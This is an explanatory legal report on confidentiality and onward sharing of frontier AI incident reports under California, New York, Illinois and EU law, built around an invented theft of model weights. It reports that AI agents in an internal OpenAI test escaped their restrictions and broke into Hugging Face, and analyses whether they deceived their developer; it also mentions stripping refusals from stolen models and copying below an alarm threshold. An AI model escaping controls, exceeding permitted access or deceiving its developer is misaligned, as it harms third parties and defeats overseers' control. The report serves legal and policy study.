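# Confidentiality and onward sharing of frontier AI security incident reports

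## What the reports are and why their secrecy matters

In a frontier AI security incident report, the developer of a highly capable AI model informs a government office that something has gone badly wrong with the model or its protection. For example, someone may have stolen a copy of the model or tampered with it, or the developer may have lost control of it. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that require such reports in certain cases. Most of what developers file is not made public. Whether a report about a foreign government's break-in reaches an agency that can respond therefore depends on secrecy and sharing rules, which differ between jurisdictions.

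### Model weights and why a state might steal them

A modern AI model is mostly a very long list of numbers called weights. California's statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a weight as "a numerical parameter in a frontier model that is adjusted through training". In training, a computer runs examples through the model, measures how far the output is from the target, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this for weeks or months. The weights then stay fixed. When a user types a question, the computer turns the words into numbers and combines them with the weights, layer by layer, to produce an answer. Anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run the model without its developer.

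Training a model costs far more than copying its weights. The American state laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A ten-gigabit connection would transfer it in about 13 minutes (8 × 10^12 bits at 10^10 bits per second is 800 seconds).

The thief also escapes the developer's supervision. A company that serves its model over the internet can watch for misuse, close accounts and train the model to refuse dangerous requests. It cannot monitor, shut off or recall a stolen copy, and the thief can retrain the model to stop refusing. Developers do something similar for testing. In a statement quoted by Common Dreams, OpenAI described running models "with reduced cyber refusals for evaluation purposes" in 2026.

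Intelligence services have obvious uses for a frontier model's weights. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, calls weights a "strategic asset", and events in 2026 support that description. In April, Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model because of its capabilities. The model had reportedly found thousands of software vulnerabilities across the major operating systems on its own, and intelligence services can use such unknown flaws for espionage. On June 12, the federal government barred non-U.S. citizens from using Mythos and another model, Fable. Foreign governments have another reason to want their own copy of a model if they can lose access to it overnight.

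There is public evidence that others want the capabilities of leading AI models, though not that they have stolen the weights. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that three U.S. security agencies accused six China-based firms of extracting capabilities from leading American models by distillation, which means putting huge numbers of questions to a model and training another model on the answers. Distillation produces an imitation of the model without taking its weights.

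### The example theft

The example theft is invented. In February 2027, intruders use a contractor's login to enter the network of a San Francisco developer and copy the weights of its newest model. The company has revenue above $500 million, trained the model with more than 10^26 operations, and sells access to it in New York, Illinois and the European Union. Some days later, an engineer notices an odd volume of outgoing data. The company's investigators find tools that resemble those of a foreign intelligence service. They suspect that service but cannot prove it was responsible. The intruders took no customer records.

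In version A, nothing further happens and nobody is hurt. In version B, attackers later use the stolen copy to break into a hospital's network, equipment fails, and patients are injured. Until the hospital attack, the two versions are identical, including the thieves and the traces they left on the servers. The three state laws treat them differently because a weight theft counts as a critical safety incident, which developers must report, only if it "results in death or bodily injury".

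### The laws

| Law | In force | Receiving office |
|---|---|---|
| California: SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) |
| New York: RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | January 1, 2027 | An office in the Department of Financial Services (the DFS office) |
| Illinois: SB 315 | January 1, 2027 | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| European Union: Article 55 of the AI Act, with its Code of Practice | August 2, 2025 | AI Office of the European Commission |

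The three state laws are similar. New York's amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats California's definitions almost word for word, and Illinois followed both. The laws apply to very few companies. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* put the number of large developers under California's law at roughly five to eight, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. CSIS found that the European regime covers more models and a wider set of harms than any of the state laws.

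California's entry may change. In November 2026 the state administration recommended expanding incident reporting (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to put "full incident reporting" into law, according to *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules* (Wolffe, 2026). Lawmakers had drafted bills by early December but had passed none of them.

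### What sets an incident report apart

SB 53 requires the reporting form to cover only the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident was associated with the developer's internal use of a model. New York requires the same four items. Neither list includes the suspected attacker or the technical traces. Developers in California file through a portal that is also open to members of the public. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page describes the portal as confidential.

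An incident report is different from the safety framework, which a large developer must publish on its own website. Illinois developers have until 2028 to publish theirs, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The framework is a standing plan for how the company assesses catastrophic risks, protects unreleased weights and responds to incidents. The company may black out trade secrets and security details if it explains in general terms what it removed and why. In the example theft, the company might well have promised in its framework to strictly control access to the weights, but only the incident report would show that a contractor's login was enough to get past those controls.

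A whistleblower's disclosure comes from an employee, often against the company's wishes, and the law on such disclosures is mainly meant to prevent retaliation. The protected group can be small. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents". *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments narrowed eligibility in California, and CSIS found no whistleblower protection in the RAISE Act. So if the San Francisco company decided to keep quiet, an engineer who disagreed could not assume that the law would protect a disclosure.

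Data-breach law requires companies to notify customers when personal data is compromised. The law-firm article *Illinois takes aim at frontier AI* contrasts this trigger with that of the new incident reports. The intruders in the example took weights but no customer records, so data-breach law would not require the company to notify customers in either version A or version B, although a contract might.

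### The trouble with a full report, and with a thin one

To find the intruders, an investigator needs to know which login they used, where the data went, what tools they left behind, when they were active and which alarm detected them. A thief who obtained a report containing these facts would learn which of his movements the company had noticed and, by elimination, which it had missed. He could then abandon the server the company had found and keep using the others. A rival would learn how the company stores and guards its most valuable possession. In version B, lawyers for the injured patients would learn, in the company's own words, when it knew of the theft and which safeguard had failed.

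Trade secret law and public-records law both bear on this worry. A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The weights qualify, and so may the layout of the servers that hold them or the settings of the alarms. Protection ends once the information becomes generally known, and an owner who hands it out carelessly may lose it sooner. Public-records law lets anyone, including a journalist, a competitor or someone acting for a foreign government, request documents that a public body holds, unless an exemption applies. A developer's detailed account of its defenses becomes such a document when the developer sends it to a state office. All three states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws, and the EU has its own confidentiality rules, but an exemption from public requests does not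 by itself stop a court from ordering disclosure.

A careful company lawyer will be tempted to write as little as the form permits, such as that an unauthorized party accessed model weights on a certain date and the company is investigating. Nobody could use that to trace the attacker or check another company's network for the same intruder. If the receiving office never shares a detailed, candid report, that report is no more useful to anyone outside the office than the minimal one.

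### Four audiences

The information in a report has four possible audiences, and they need quite different things from it.

The receiving office has to judge whether the event qualifies, how serious it is, whether the danger continues and whom to call. How much technical detail it can use depends on the kind of office. Cal OES is an emergency-management agency, and it contains the California Cybersecurity Integration Center (Cal-CSIC), which the Governor of California (2026) has described as the state's hub for cyber threat intelligence and incident coordination. New York's reports go to a financial regulator. The legislatures may also have expected different things of their offices. According to California's findings, reporting enables government to "monitor, assess, and respond effectively", while the matching sentence in New York's bill keeps only "monitor effectively". Legislative findings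 impose no duties, so this difference only hints at what each legislature expected.

Other agencies hold most of the power to act against a state attacker. The FBI can investigate the break-in, the National Security Agency can look for the attackers abroad, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency can warn likely victims. All of them need the raw details that a developer is most reluctant to write down, along with its suspicions about who did it and an honest account of what the stolen model can do. They need this information quickly, because intruders change servers and delete logs. In version A, a prompt warning might allow hospitals to prepare before anyone used the model to attack them.

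The attack method is the part of a report that other developers can use. If the intruders got in through a contractor's login, every company that employs the same contractor should check its own records that day. Developers don't need the victim's name, though they may guess it because there are so few companies in the field.

Other developers and the public had to rely on voluntary disclosure in the summer of 2026, when AI agents in an internal OpenAI test escaped their restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No one stole model weights, but the case is the closest thing to a test of California's reporting system so far. A Cal OES official told a legislative hearing in August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. OpenAI published preliminary findings itself "to help defenders understand what happened". It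 also let in outside investigators. Their access was valuable, but OpenAI, which had the most to lose from their findings, set the limits. They could examine only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although the company had detected irregular activity in May, and they agreed not to assess its safeguards or how well it had handled the aftermath.

Finally, the public needs to know how often incidents happen, how serious they are, and whether the office that received a report acted on it, but it does not need details such as server addresses. In CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say*, one expert said, "What happens inside frontier AI companies now clearly affects everyone outside of them." Legislators need the same information to decide whether to change a law, and California's legislators have not had it. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who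 chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53."

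## Working out whether a report is owed and who receives it

The developer, usually through its lawyers, is the first to decide whether an incident report is owed. A government office cannot ask about a theft it has never heard of, so whether it learns of one depends largely on how the company reads the law. In the example theft, the San Francisco company has to compare what happened with the legal definition of a critical safety incident. It needs to work out which offices receive a report only if the theft meets that definition.

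### The injury threshold

California, New York and Illinois share a four-part definition of a critical safety incident. The part on weights covers "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights", but only when this "results in death or bodily injury". Exfiltration means copying data out of a network. Modification means tampering, such as secretly retraining the model to obey a hidden command.

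Nobody is hurt in version A, so the theft does not qualify under the part on weights. It does not fit the rest of the definition either:

- Harm from a catastrophic risk. This requires death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in lost or damaged property, in an incident where the model does something on a short list, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The company may well value its weights at more than $1 billion, and the laws count intangible property, but people copied this model. It did nothing on the list.
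- Loss of control of a model, causing death or bodily injury. Version A has no injuries.
- A model's use of deceptive techniques against its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. In version A the intruders deceived the developer, and the model did not.

The company therefore owes none of the three states a report, even though a foreign intelligence service may now be running its newest model. It can lawfully keep quiet, but the text of SB 53 in AGORA prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, and the other two states copied the rule. SB 53 encourages voluntary reports only of critical safety incidents in models below the frontier threshold. It does not encourage a frontier developer to report an incident that falls short of that definition.

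Two months before it passed, California's bill would have covered version A. Its definition at the time counted unauthorized access to weights, or their modification or exfiltration, even without any injury, according to a July 2025 analysis by legislative staff (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025). Lawmakers had added the injury condition by September 11. The committee's analysis of that date lists changes made "to address opposition concerns", including one that limited certain categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, still opposed the bill, while Anthropic supported it. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, also attributed the weakening of the bill to industry lobbying.

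A lawyer could argue that the injury condition applies only to exfiltration, the last item before it, so that unauthorized access is reportable even without injury. That argument is unlikely to succeed, because it would require a developer to report an intruder who only looked at the weights but not one who took them without causing injury.

New York narrowed its law too. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 treated theft of weights as a reportable "safety incident" if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if no one had been hurt. That version defined "critical harm" as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, according to CCIA, a technology trade association. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. The amendment added California's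 injury condition. According to IAPP's *The new frontier*, it brought New York "neatly into alignment" with California.

New York might be able to close the gap without another statute. Under the amended act in the New York State Senate text, the DFS office may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency. A developer would probably object that the office cannot restore by rule what the legislature removed, and it is unclear who would win. Cal OES has no comparable power. California's Department of Technology must review SB 53's definitions every year, but only those that determine which models and companies the law covers.

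### When a later attack counts

The injuries in Version B easily meet the injury threshold. The laws require "bodily injury" without the word "serious" and set no minimum number of victims, so one patient with a broken wrist would be enough. It is unclear whether the theft "results in" those injuries, because the thieves caused them some time later by using what they had taken, and none of the three laws defines the phrase.

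Courts usually begin by asking whether the harm would have happened anyway. If the attackers could have broken into the hospital just as easily with a model anyone can download, the developer could argue that the theft made no difference. To test that argument, someone would have to establish which model the attackers used and what it contributed. The evidence would be on the hospital's servers and the attackers' machines, which the developer has no access to.

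Courts also ask whether the connection between an event and the harm is close enough to count in law, and they sometimes hold that a later, deliberate crime by someone else breaks it. The company could argue that the hospital attack was such a crime, but that argument would probably fail. Stolen weights cannot hurt anyone until somebody runs them, so nearly every injury from them will involve a later act by the thief or by someone the thief supplied. If that act broke the connection, the part of the definition on stolen weights would cover almost nothing, and courts avoid readings that leave a provision without effect.

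Version B is therefore probably reportable in all three states if there is decent evidence that the attackers used the stolen copy. The company would not be admitting blame for the injuries by reporting it. New York's act expressly leaves a large developer free to assert that someone else was responsible for them.

A theft becomes a critical safety incident only when someone is hurt, so none of the reporting deadlines (15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and Illinois) can start on the day of the theft. The company also has to find out about the injuries and connect them to its model. California's deadline runs from "discovering" the incident. New York and Illinois require less certainty, and the company must report once it knows enough to reasonably believe that a critical safety incident has occurred. If the hospital's investigators told the company that the attackers had probably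 used its model, that might be enough to start the deadline in New York and Illinois, but not in California, while the company was still checking the claim.

None of the three laws directly orders a developer to look for victims of a stolen copy of its model. The closest provision requires a large developer to describe in its published safety framework how it identifies critical safety incidents, and then to follow that description. A developer would therefore have to track misuse of stolen weights if its framework promised to, but vaguer wording would leave it more discretion.

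The penalties give a large developer some reason to report when it is unsure whether a report is owed. Failure to report can cost it up to $1 million for a first violation in New York or Illinois and up to $3 million for a later one. The September committee analysis put California's maximum at $1 million, down from $10 million in an earlier draft. In New York and Illinois, smaller frontier developers must also report, but only large ones face penalties for failing to file.

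### The receiving offices

In California, developers file the report with Cal OES through a portal on the Cal-CSIC website. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page directs them to the same portal for their periodic summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Cal OES must review every critical safety incident report from a developer, but may choose whether to review one from a member of the public.

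New York's report goes to the DFS office, which answers to the state's superintendent of financial services. Before any incident, a large developer must file a disclosure statement there naming a main contact and two backups, so the office should know whom to call. Illinois requires a similar statement.

The enrolled text of SB 315 from the Illinois General Assembly requires a developer to report to two recipients, the Attorney General and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*, a statement from the bill's sponsor, names the same two. The emergency agency must set up the filing system in consultation with the Attorney General, and both must review what developers send.

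California and New York had also planned to involve their attorneys general. In the July 2025 version of SB 53, the Attorney General would have received the reports, reviewed them, and brought any lawsuit for penalties. By September, Cal OES had replaced the Attorney General as recipient. The committee's list of concessions to opponents does not include this change, though it does include the removal of the Attorney General's power to redefine which developers the bill covered. New York's 2025 text named the attorney general and the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services, and the 2026 amendment replaced both with the DFS office.

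Neither legislature left a clear public explanation for its switch, so the reasons are partly guesswork. Cal OES already had a cybersecurity center that could host a portal and read technical reports, and New York's financial regulator already takes cybersecurity notices from banks and insurers. In both states, the change also means a developer no longer sends its first account of a security failure straight to the official who can sue over it. That separation is incomplete, because California's Attorney General can still transmit incident reports to other parts of government. In Illinois, the Attorney General both receives the report and is the only official who can sue for penalties under the act.

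None of the four offices is a federal agency, and federal agencies hold most of the power to act against a nation-state attacker. For the example theft, this matters more than which of the four receives the report.

### The 24-hour duty

All three laws contain a separate, faster duty. When a developer learns that a critical safety incident is about to kill or seriously injure someone, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which can be any law enforcement or public safety agency with jurisdiction. In the example theft, the FBI would be an obvious choice, and the company could call it without waiting for a state office to pass on a report. But the laws leave the choice to the developer, so a company that told only the San Francisco police might argue that it had complied.

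The 24-hour duty applies only to a critical safety incident, and a weight theft becomes one only once somebody has been hurt. If the company in version A learned, a week after the theft, that the thieves were preparing to attack hospitals, the duty would not apply even though people would be in imminent danger. In version B, the duty would apply after the first injuries if the attackers seemed likely to hurt more people.

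This looks like a side effect of late changes to California's bill. When the committee proposed the 24-hour duty in July 2025, a theft counted as a critical safety incident even if it injured no one, so the duty would have worked as an early warning. Lawmakers then added the injury condition and kept the duty. A court might read the provision generously because its purpose is to prevent deaths, but a company that followed the definition would have a good defense. The part of the definition on deceptive models requires no injury, so a developer could still have to warn the authorities about a dangerous model before it hurt anyone.

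It is less clear whether a developer that has called the police within 24 hours still owes the ordinary report:

- In California, the ordinary duty to report to Cal OES begins with the words "Subject to paragraph (2)", as the codified section at Counsel Stack shows, and paragraph (2) is the 24-hour duty. The September committee analysis summarized the rule as a 15-day report "unless" there is an imminent threat, in which case the developer reports to law enforcement. On that reading Cal OES might never hear from the developer about the most urgent incidents. The words could also mean only that the faster duty takes priority.
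- New York uses almost the same "subject to" wording. The law firm Wiley nevertheless reads the act as requiring both steps. According to its client alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a developer that has gone to law enforcement must still report to the DFS office within 72 hours.
- Illinois left out "subject to" and put the two duties side by side, so a developer there owes both. The sponsor's statement describes the 24 hours as a shorter deadline for reporting to the two Illinois offices, but the enrolled text lets the developer go to another suitable authority.

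A cautious company would do both everywhere, because the additional form is short and skipping it in California would mean relying on one word in a committee summary.

### Accepting a federal report instead

The states also prepared for a possible federal reporting system. Cal OES may adopt a regulation designating a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute. The federal reporting standard must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. A developer that declares to Cal OES that it will use the substitute satisfies California's reporting section by meeting the federal standard, and violates California law if it breaks that standard.

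If Cal OES designated a federal rule, California could lose its own copy of incident reports, because the rule does not have to provide for any report to the state. A federal agency would receive the reports directly. New York avoided this problem by requiring developers who use the federal route to send the DFS office a copy at the same time.

In Illinois, the emergency agency "shall designate" one or more federal documents, where California and New York wrote "may". But the Illinois conditions are tougher, since the federal document must also require independent audits comparable to those in the Illinois act. If no federal document meets the conditions, the agency cannot designate one.

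None of the three offices appears to have designated anything by early December 2026. The nearest candidates are proposals in Congress. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, that would create federal incident reporting and restrict state laws on AI model development for three years. The FRONTIER Act, also proposed, would override the incident-reporting rules of all three states. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, warns that, as the bill is drafted, its override of state law could survive even if a court struck down the new federal duties, which would leave developers with no duty to report under either system.

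For the example theft in February 2027, the company should therefore plan on filing with the states. A federal substitute would not necessarily help in version A, because the states would accept a federal rule that copied their threshold as well as a stricter one that covered thefts without injuries.

### The Hugging Face incident

SB 53's reporting threshold had its first public test in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the state said the incident fell below the threshold. On that reading, OpenAI did not owe Cal OES a report.

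Two lawyers had already worked through the definition before the state's answer came out. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), found that three of the four parts require actual harm of a kind that had not occurred. There had been no physical injury, and the financial damage was limited. That left the part on deceptive models, which has several conditions that must all be met:

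- The model must have used deceptive techniques against its developer. The agents had got around OpenAI's restrictions, but it was unclear whether they had tried to hide this or had simply used every means available to finish the task.
- The behavior must have happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. OpenAI was testing offensive hacking skills at the time, but as far as the authors knew, it had not designed the test to produce an attack on a real company. They thought this condition was arguably met.
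- The incident must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena considered this the hardest condition to satisfy, because the incident was a long way from mass injury or a billion dollars in damage.

They concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report under any of the three state laws, since the definitions are identical. Their main objection is that a developer may have to investigate thoroughly to find out whether a model was deceptive or whether catastrophic risk had increased, yet an incident report is meant to start that kind of investigation. Version B has the same problem because the company owes no report until it connects its stolen weights to the hospital, but the agencies best able to make that connection may not know about the theft until the company reports it.

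One argument for starting with modest laws is that AI changes faster than detailed rules can. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three states by the Washington think tank AEI, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for this reason. Arnold and Llerena also favor transparency, but they argue that a report this short takes so little effort that the law could require it for many more events, including model thefts that have not yet hurt anyone. This seems right for weight theft in particular, because a theft is a reasonably definite event that a developer can recognize without first deciding what a model intended or how much risk it added.

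The Hugging Face incident shows that a serious break-in can be public knowledge and still fall outside the reporting system. Because no weights were stolen, it doesn't directly show how Cal OES would read "results in". OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen the law in August (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, 2026), and the state's Attorney General sued the company over the incident in November (CalMatters, *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack*, 2026).

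### The example theft, office by office

The table assumes that by February 2027 the three states have not changed their definitions or accepted a federal substitute. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the European duty depends instead on the definition of a serious incident.

| Recipient | Version A: nobody is hurt | Version B: hospital patients are injured |
|---|---|---|
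| Cal OES, through the Cal-CSIC portal | No report owed | Report probably owed within 15 days of discovery; unclear if the developer has already used the 24-hour route |
| DFS office, New York | No report owed | Report probably owed within 72 hours, even after a call to law enforcement |
| Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security | No report owed | Report probably owed within 72 hours |
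| Illinois Attorney General | No report owed | Same report, same deadline |
| An authority the developer chooses, such as the FBI | No duty under the state laws, even if an attack seems imminent | Disclosure owed within 24 hours if more deaths or serious injuries are imminent |
| AI Office, European Union | Depends on the EU definition of a serious incident | Probably owed, subject to the same definition |

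## Writing and filing the report while protecting trade secrets

In version B, the San Francisco company learns that attackers probably used its stolen model against a hospital. It has 72 hours to file in New York and 15 days in California. The form requires so little information that the company can fairly easily satisfy the law without revealing how it guards its weights, but writing a report that another agency could act on is harder.

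### The four required items

California's section, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, and New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) list the same four items. The right-hand column gives roughly the shortest adequate answers for version B.

| Required item | A bare answer |
|---|---|
| Date of the incident | April 20, 2027 |
| Reasons it qualifies | Someone copied model weights, and people suffered bodily injury as a result |
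| Short and plain statement | Attackers used a stolen copy of our model in a cyberattack that injured hospital patients |
| Whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model | No |

The form has no questions about how the intruders got in, what else they took, whether the danger continues or even which model they copied. The European Commission's reporting template requires more information.

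The incident date and the question about "internal use" need some thought. The theft happened in February but became a critical safety incident only when patients were hurt in April, so a careful company would give both dates. Neither law defines "internal use", but the clearest case is a model that only the developer's own staff can run. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) states that most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were copies of an unreleased research model. In a report on that incident, the developer would have answered "yes". In the example theft, the intruders copied a model that the company already sells, so the right answer is probably "no".

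The company may omit a great deal from the report, but it may not mislead. The New York State Senate text of the amended RAISE Act makes an exception for statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. The company could lawfully omit the contractor's login, but it could not write that all access controls had worked as designed if it knew otherwise. The right to black out trade secrets covers only documents that a developer publishes, so the company has to decide what to leave out of an incident report before writing it.

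### Two drafts of the same statement

An engineer who had spent three months on the investigation might write this:

> On February 9, 2027, intruders entered our network using the login of an engineer at [contractor], whose account did not require a hardware key. They reached our storage cluster through the build server and copied all 1.1 terabytes of [model]'s weights to a rented server at [address]. The copying took 31 hours at about 80 megabits per second, and our transfer alarm doesn't go off below 100. The tools they left behind prove that [country]'s intelligence service was responsible. Our lawyers have concluded that we should have closed this gap after last year's audit. On April 20 the attackers used the copy to break into [hospital], where infusion pumps failed and injured three patients.

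An adequate version is about as long:

> In February 2027 an unauthorized party copied the weights of [model] from our network. On April 20 a cyberattack on a hospital injured at least three patients. On May 3 the hospital's investigators gave us evidence that the attackers probably used the stolen copy. We suspect a group working for a foreign government but have not confirmed this. We cannot recall the copy or shut it off, so further attacks are possible. We hold technical evidence that could help other organizations detect the intruders, and we will give it to a suitable agency through a secure channel. You can reach [name] at [number] at any hour.

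The cuts have different reasons behind them:

- **The contractor and the missing hardware key.** Other intruders could try the same route at every company that employs this contractor. The contractor's other clients need a warning, but the company can give them one directly.
- **The build server and the storage cluster.** These amount to a partial map of the network. A rival would find it useful, and so would the next thief.
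- **The speed of the copying and the alarm setting.** Anyone who reads that sentence knows how to steal the next model without setting off the alarm.
- **The address of the rented server.** The FBI would want this fact more than any other in the draft. The intruders would abandon the server if they learned that the company had found it. It belongs in a direct call to the FBI.
- **The named country.** Similar tools support a suspicion and do not prove it, since one service can imitate another's. If the accusation turned out to be wrong, the company would have put a false statement in a government file.
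- **The lawyers' conclusion.** It is privileged, it is an admission, and no item on the form calls for it.
- **The hospital's name.** This is the most debatable cut, because the receiving office may want to call the hospital. But the patients' privacy is at stake, and the office can get the name from the company by telephone.

Three sentences in the adequate draft go beyond what the law requires: the suspicion about a foreign government, the warning that the danger continues, and the offer of evidence. They are the most important sentences for getting the report to an agency that can act against a state attacker, because an official who read only the answers in the table would have no particular reason to call the FBI. The risk is that the attackers could read these extra sentences and learn that the company had noticed the theft and suspected a government, though they may well have assumed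 as much after the hospital attack.

### Amending the report

A first report filed within 72 hours will often be incomplete or partly wrong. In both states, a developer that discovers more after filing its initial report "may file an amended report". Neither state requires one, so a company could file the adequate draft in May, identify the attackers in July and never amend its report. The ban on misleading statements also doesn't clearly require a company to correct a statement that was reasonable when the company made it.

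New York can change this by regulation. The act mentions "post-critical safety incident information" as something else the DFS office may consider requiring. A rule requiring a follow-up report after 30 or 60 days would suit the example theft well, because the useful facts emerge after the 72-hour deadline.

Until then, a company can amend its report voluntarily. It should date each version and separate new facts from corrections, so that an agency holding the first version can tell what has changed. An amendment is also a good place to withdraw a suspicion that later evidence did not support.

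### How a secret survives disclosure to a regulator

The adequate draft contains no trade secrets. It doesn't disclose any weights, and no one is likely to claim that the theft itself is a trade secret. Protecting trade secrets becomes a problem when the receiving office later asks for a network diagram, the server logs or the alarm settings.

Federal law protects a trade secret only if its owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret. California's statute requires efforts that are reasonable under the circumstances. New York has no general trade-secret statute, and its courts weigh several common-law factors, including how well the owner guarded the information. None of these tests requires absolute secrecy. An owner can share the information with employees, suppliers and regulators as long as they have a duty to keep it confidential.

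The Supreme Court considered what happens to secrets in a regulator's hands in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data in order to register its pesticides. It sued over a law that let the agency publish some of the data and use it to assess competitors' applications. The Court held that trade secrets are property, so the government may owe compensation if it discloses them. Whether it owed any depended on the law in force when Monsanto filed:

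- Between 1972 and 1978, the pesticide statute let companies mark their trade secrets and promised to keep the marked material confidential. Monsanto could reasonably rely on that promise.
- Before 1972 the statute had contained no such promise, and Monsanto had no claim for data it filed then.
- After 1978 an amended statute told companies in advance how the agency could use and disclose their data. Monsanto had no claim for those filings either, provided the agency kept to the statute.

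A developer that files in 2027 can reasonably expect the state to withhold its report from the public, since both states exempt such reports from their public-records laws. But both statutes expressly allow the office that receives the report to share it with others.

If a state later repealed the exemption and published old reports, a developer might be in a stronger position than Monsanto was. Monsanto chose to file because it wanted permission to sell pesticides, and the Court treated the disclosure as part of that bargain. A developer that reports a theft gets nothing in return. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish cigarette makers' ingredient lists, because the law took their trade secrets without compensation. Still, a lawsuit works best before publication, because afterwards the company can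 hope for little more than money.

### Marking, and New York's advance request

A "confidential" label lets readers know how to treat a page and gives the company evidence that it took reasonable measures to protect the information, but it doesn't turn ordinary information into a trade secret. Courts can be strict about labels. In *Xerxe Group v. United States* (2002), a company had put a confidentiality notice on the title page of a proposal to the government, but not on each page inside, as the procurement rules required. It lost its claim that the government had wrongly disclosed its ideas. Those rules don't govern incident reports, but marking each sensitive page is easy. Marking every page of every document is less wise, since a court may conclude that the company never considered what was secret.

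New York's Freedom of Information Law also lets a company, when it submits information to a state agency, request in writing that the agency treat the information as a trade secret or as material whose release would cause substantial competitive injury. The company must give reasons. The agency must then withhold the information and store it apart from its other records until there is a final decision on whether it qualifies. If the agency reconsiders, it must notify the company and give it ten business days to respond. The company can appeal an adverse decision and then go to court, but it has the burden of proof throughout. California's Public Records Act has no equivalent procedure, so a developer there relies on its markings and a cover letter.

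When a statute already exempts the whole report, these precautions are largely unnecessary for the four items on the form, but they matter for information the state receives outside the form. New York's exemption covers an incident report that a developer submits under the act's reporting section. It is less clear that the exemption covers a network diagram emailed two weeks later or an official's notes of a telephone call. It probably doesn't cover a voluntary report in version A, because a theft that has injured nobody isn't a critical safety incident. A company that wanted to warn New York about such a theft would therefore need the advance request much more than one legally required to report.

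Markings also help if a court orders the office or the company to produce the documents, because a judge who can see which pages are sensitive can limit who reads them.

Some channels offer no protection. The California Department of Technology, which reviews the definitions in SB 53 each year, collected comments through a web form until June 2026. The department instructed people not to enter confidential or proprietary information, and under the form's terms it could publish every response with the sender's name. A company that wanted to argue for a better definition by describing a theft it had suffered would have had to leave out the confidential details.

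### Keeping counsel's investigation separate

After a theft, the company's lawyers will run their own investigation, partly to prepare for lawsuits. Two legal protections cover much of it. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers made to get or give legal advice. The work-product rule protects material a party prepares because it expects litigation. Neither protects the underlying facts, as the Supreme Court explained in *Upjohn v. United States* (1981). The patients' lawyers can ask an engineer under oath what the alarm setting was, even though they can't demand the email in which the engineer told counsel about it.

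Stating facts on the form therefore doesn't waive privilege. The company gives up nothing by reporting that someone copied its weights in February, even if it first learned this from its lawyers. The following should stay out of the report:

- counsel's views on what caused the theft and who was at fault
- notes of interviews with employees
- any analysis that a forensic firm prepared for counsel
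- discussion of whether the company broke its own safety framework

An investigation isn't privileged merely because a lawyer commissioned it. After Capital One's 2019 data breach, the bank's outside lawyers hired the security firm Mandiant to write a report. A federal court ordered the bank to hand it over to the customers who were suing. The bank already had a contract with Mandiant for much the same work, and it had given the report to about fifty employees, four regulators and an accountant. The retailer Target had done better in 2015 by running two investigations after its own breach. One was an ordinary technical inquiry, whose results it was prepared to disclose, and the other was for its lawyers. A frontier developer could do the same and write its incident report entirely from the ordinary inquiry.

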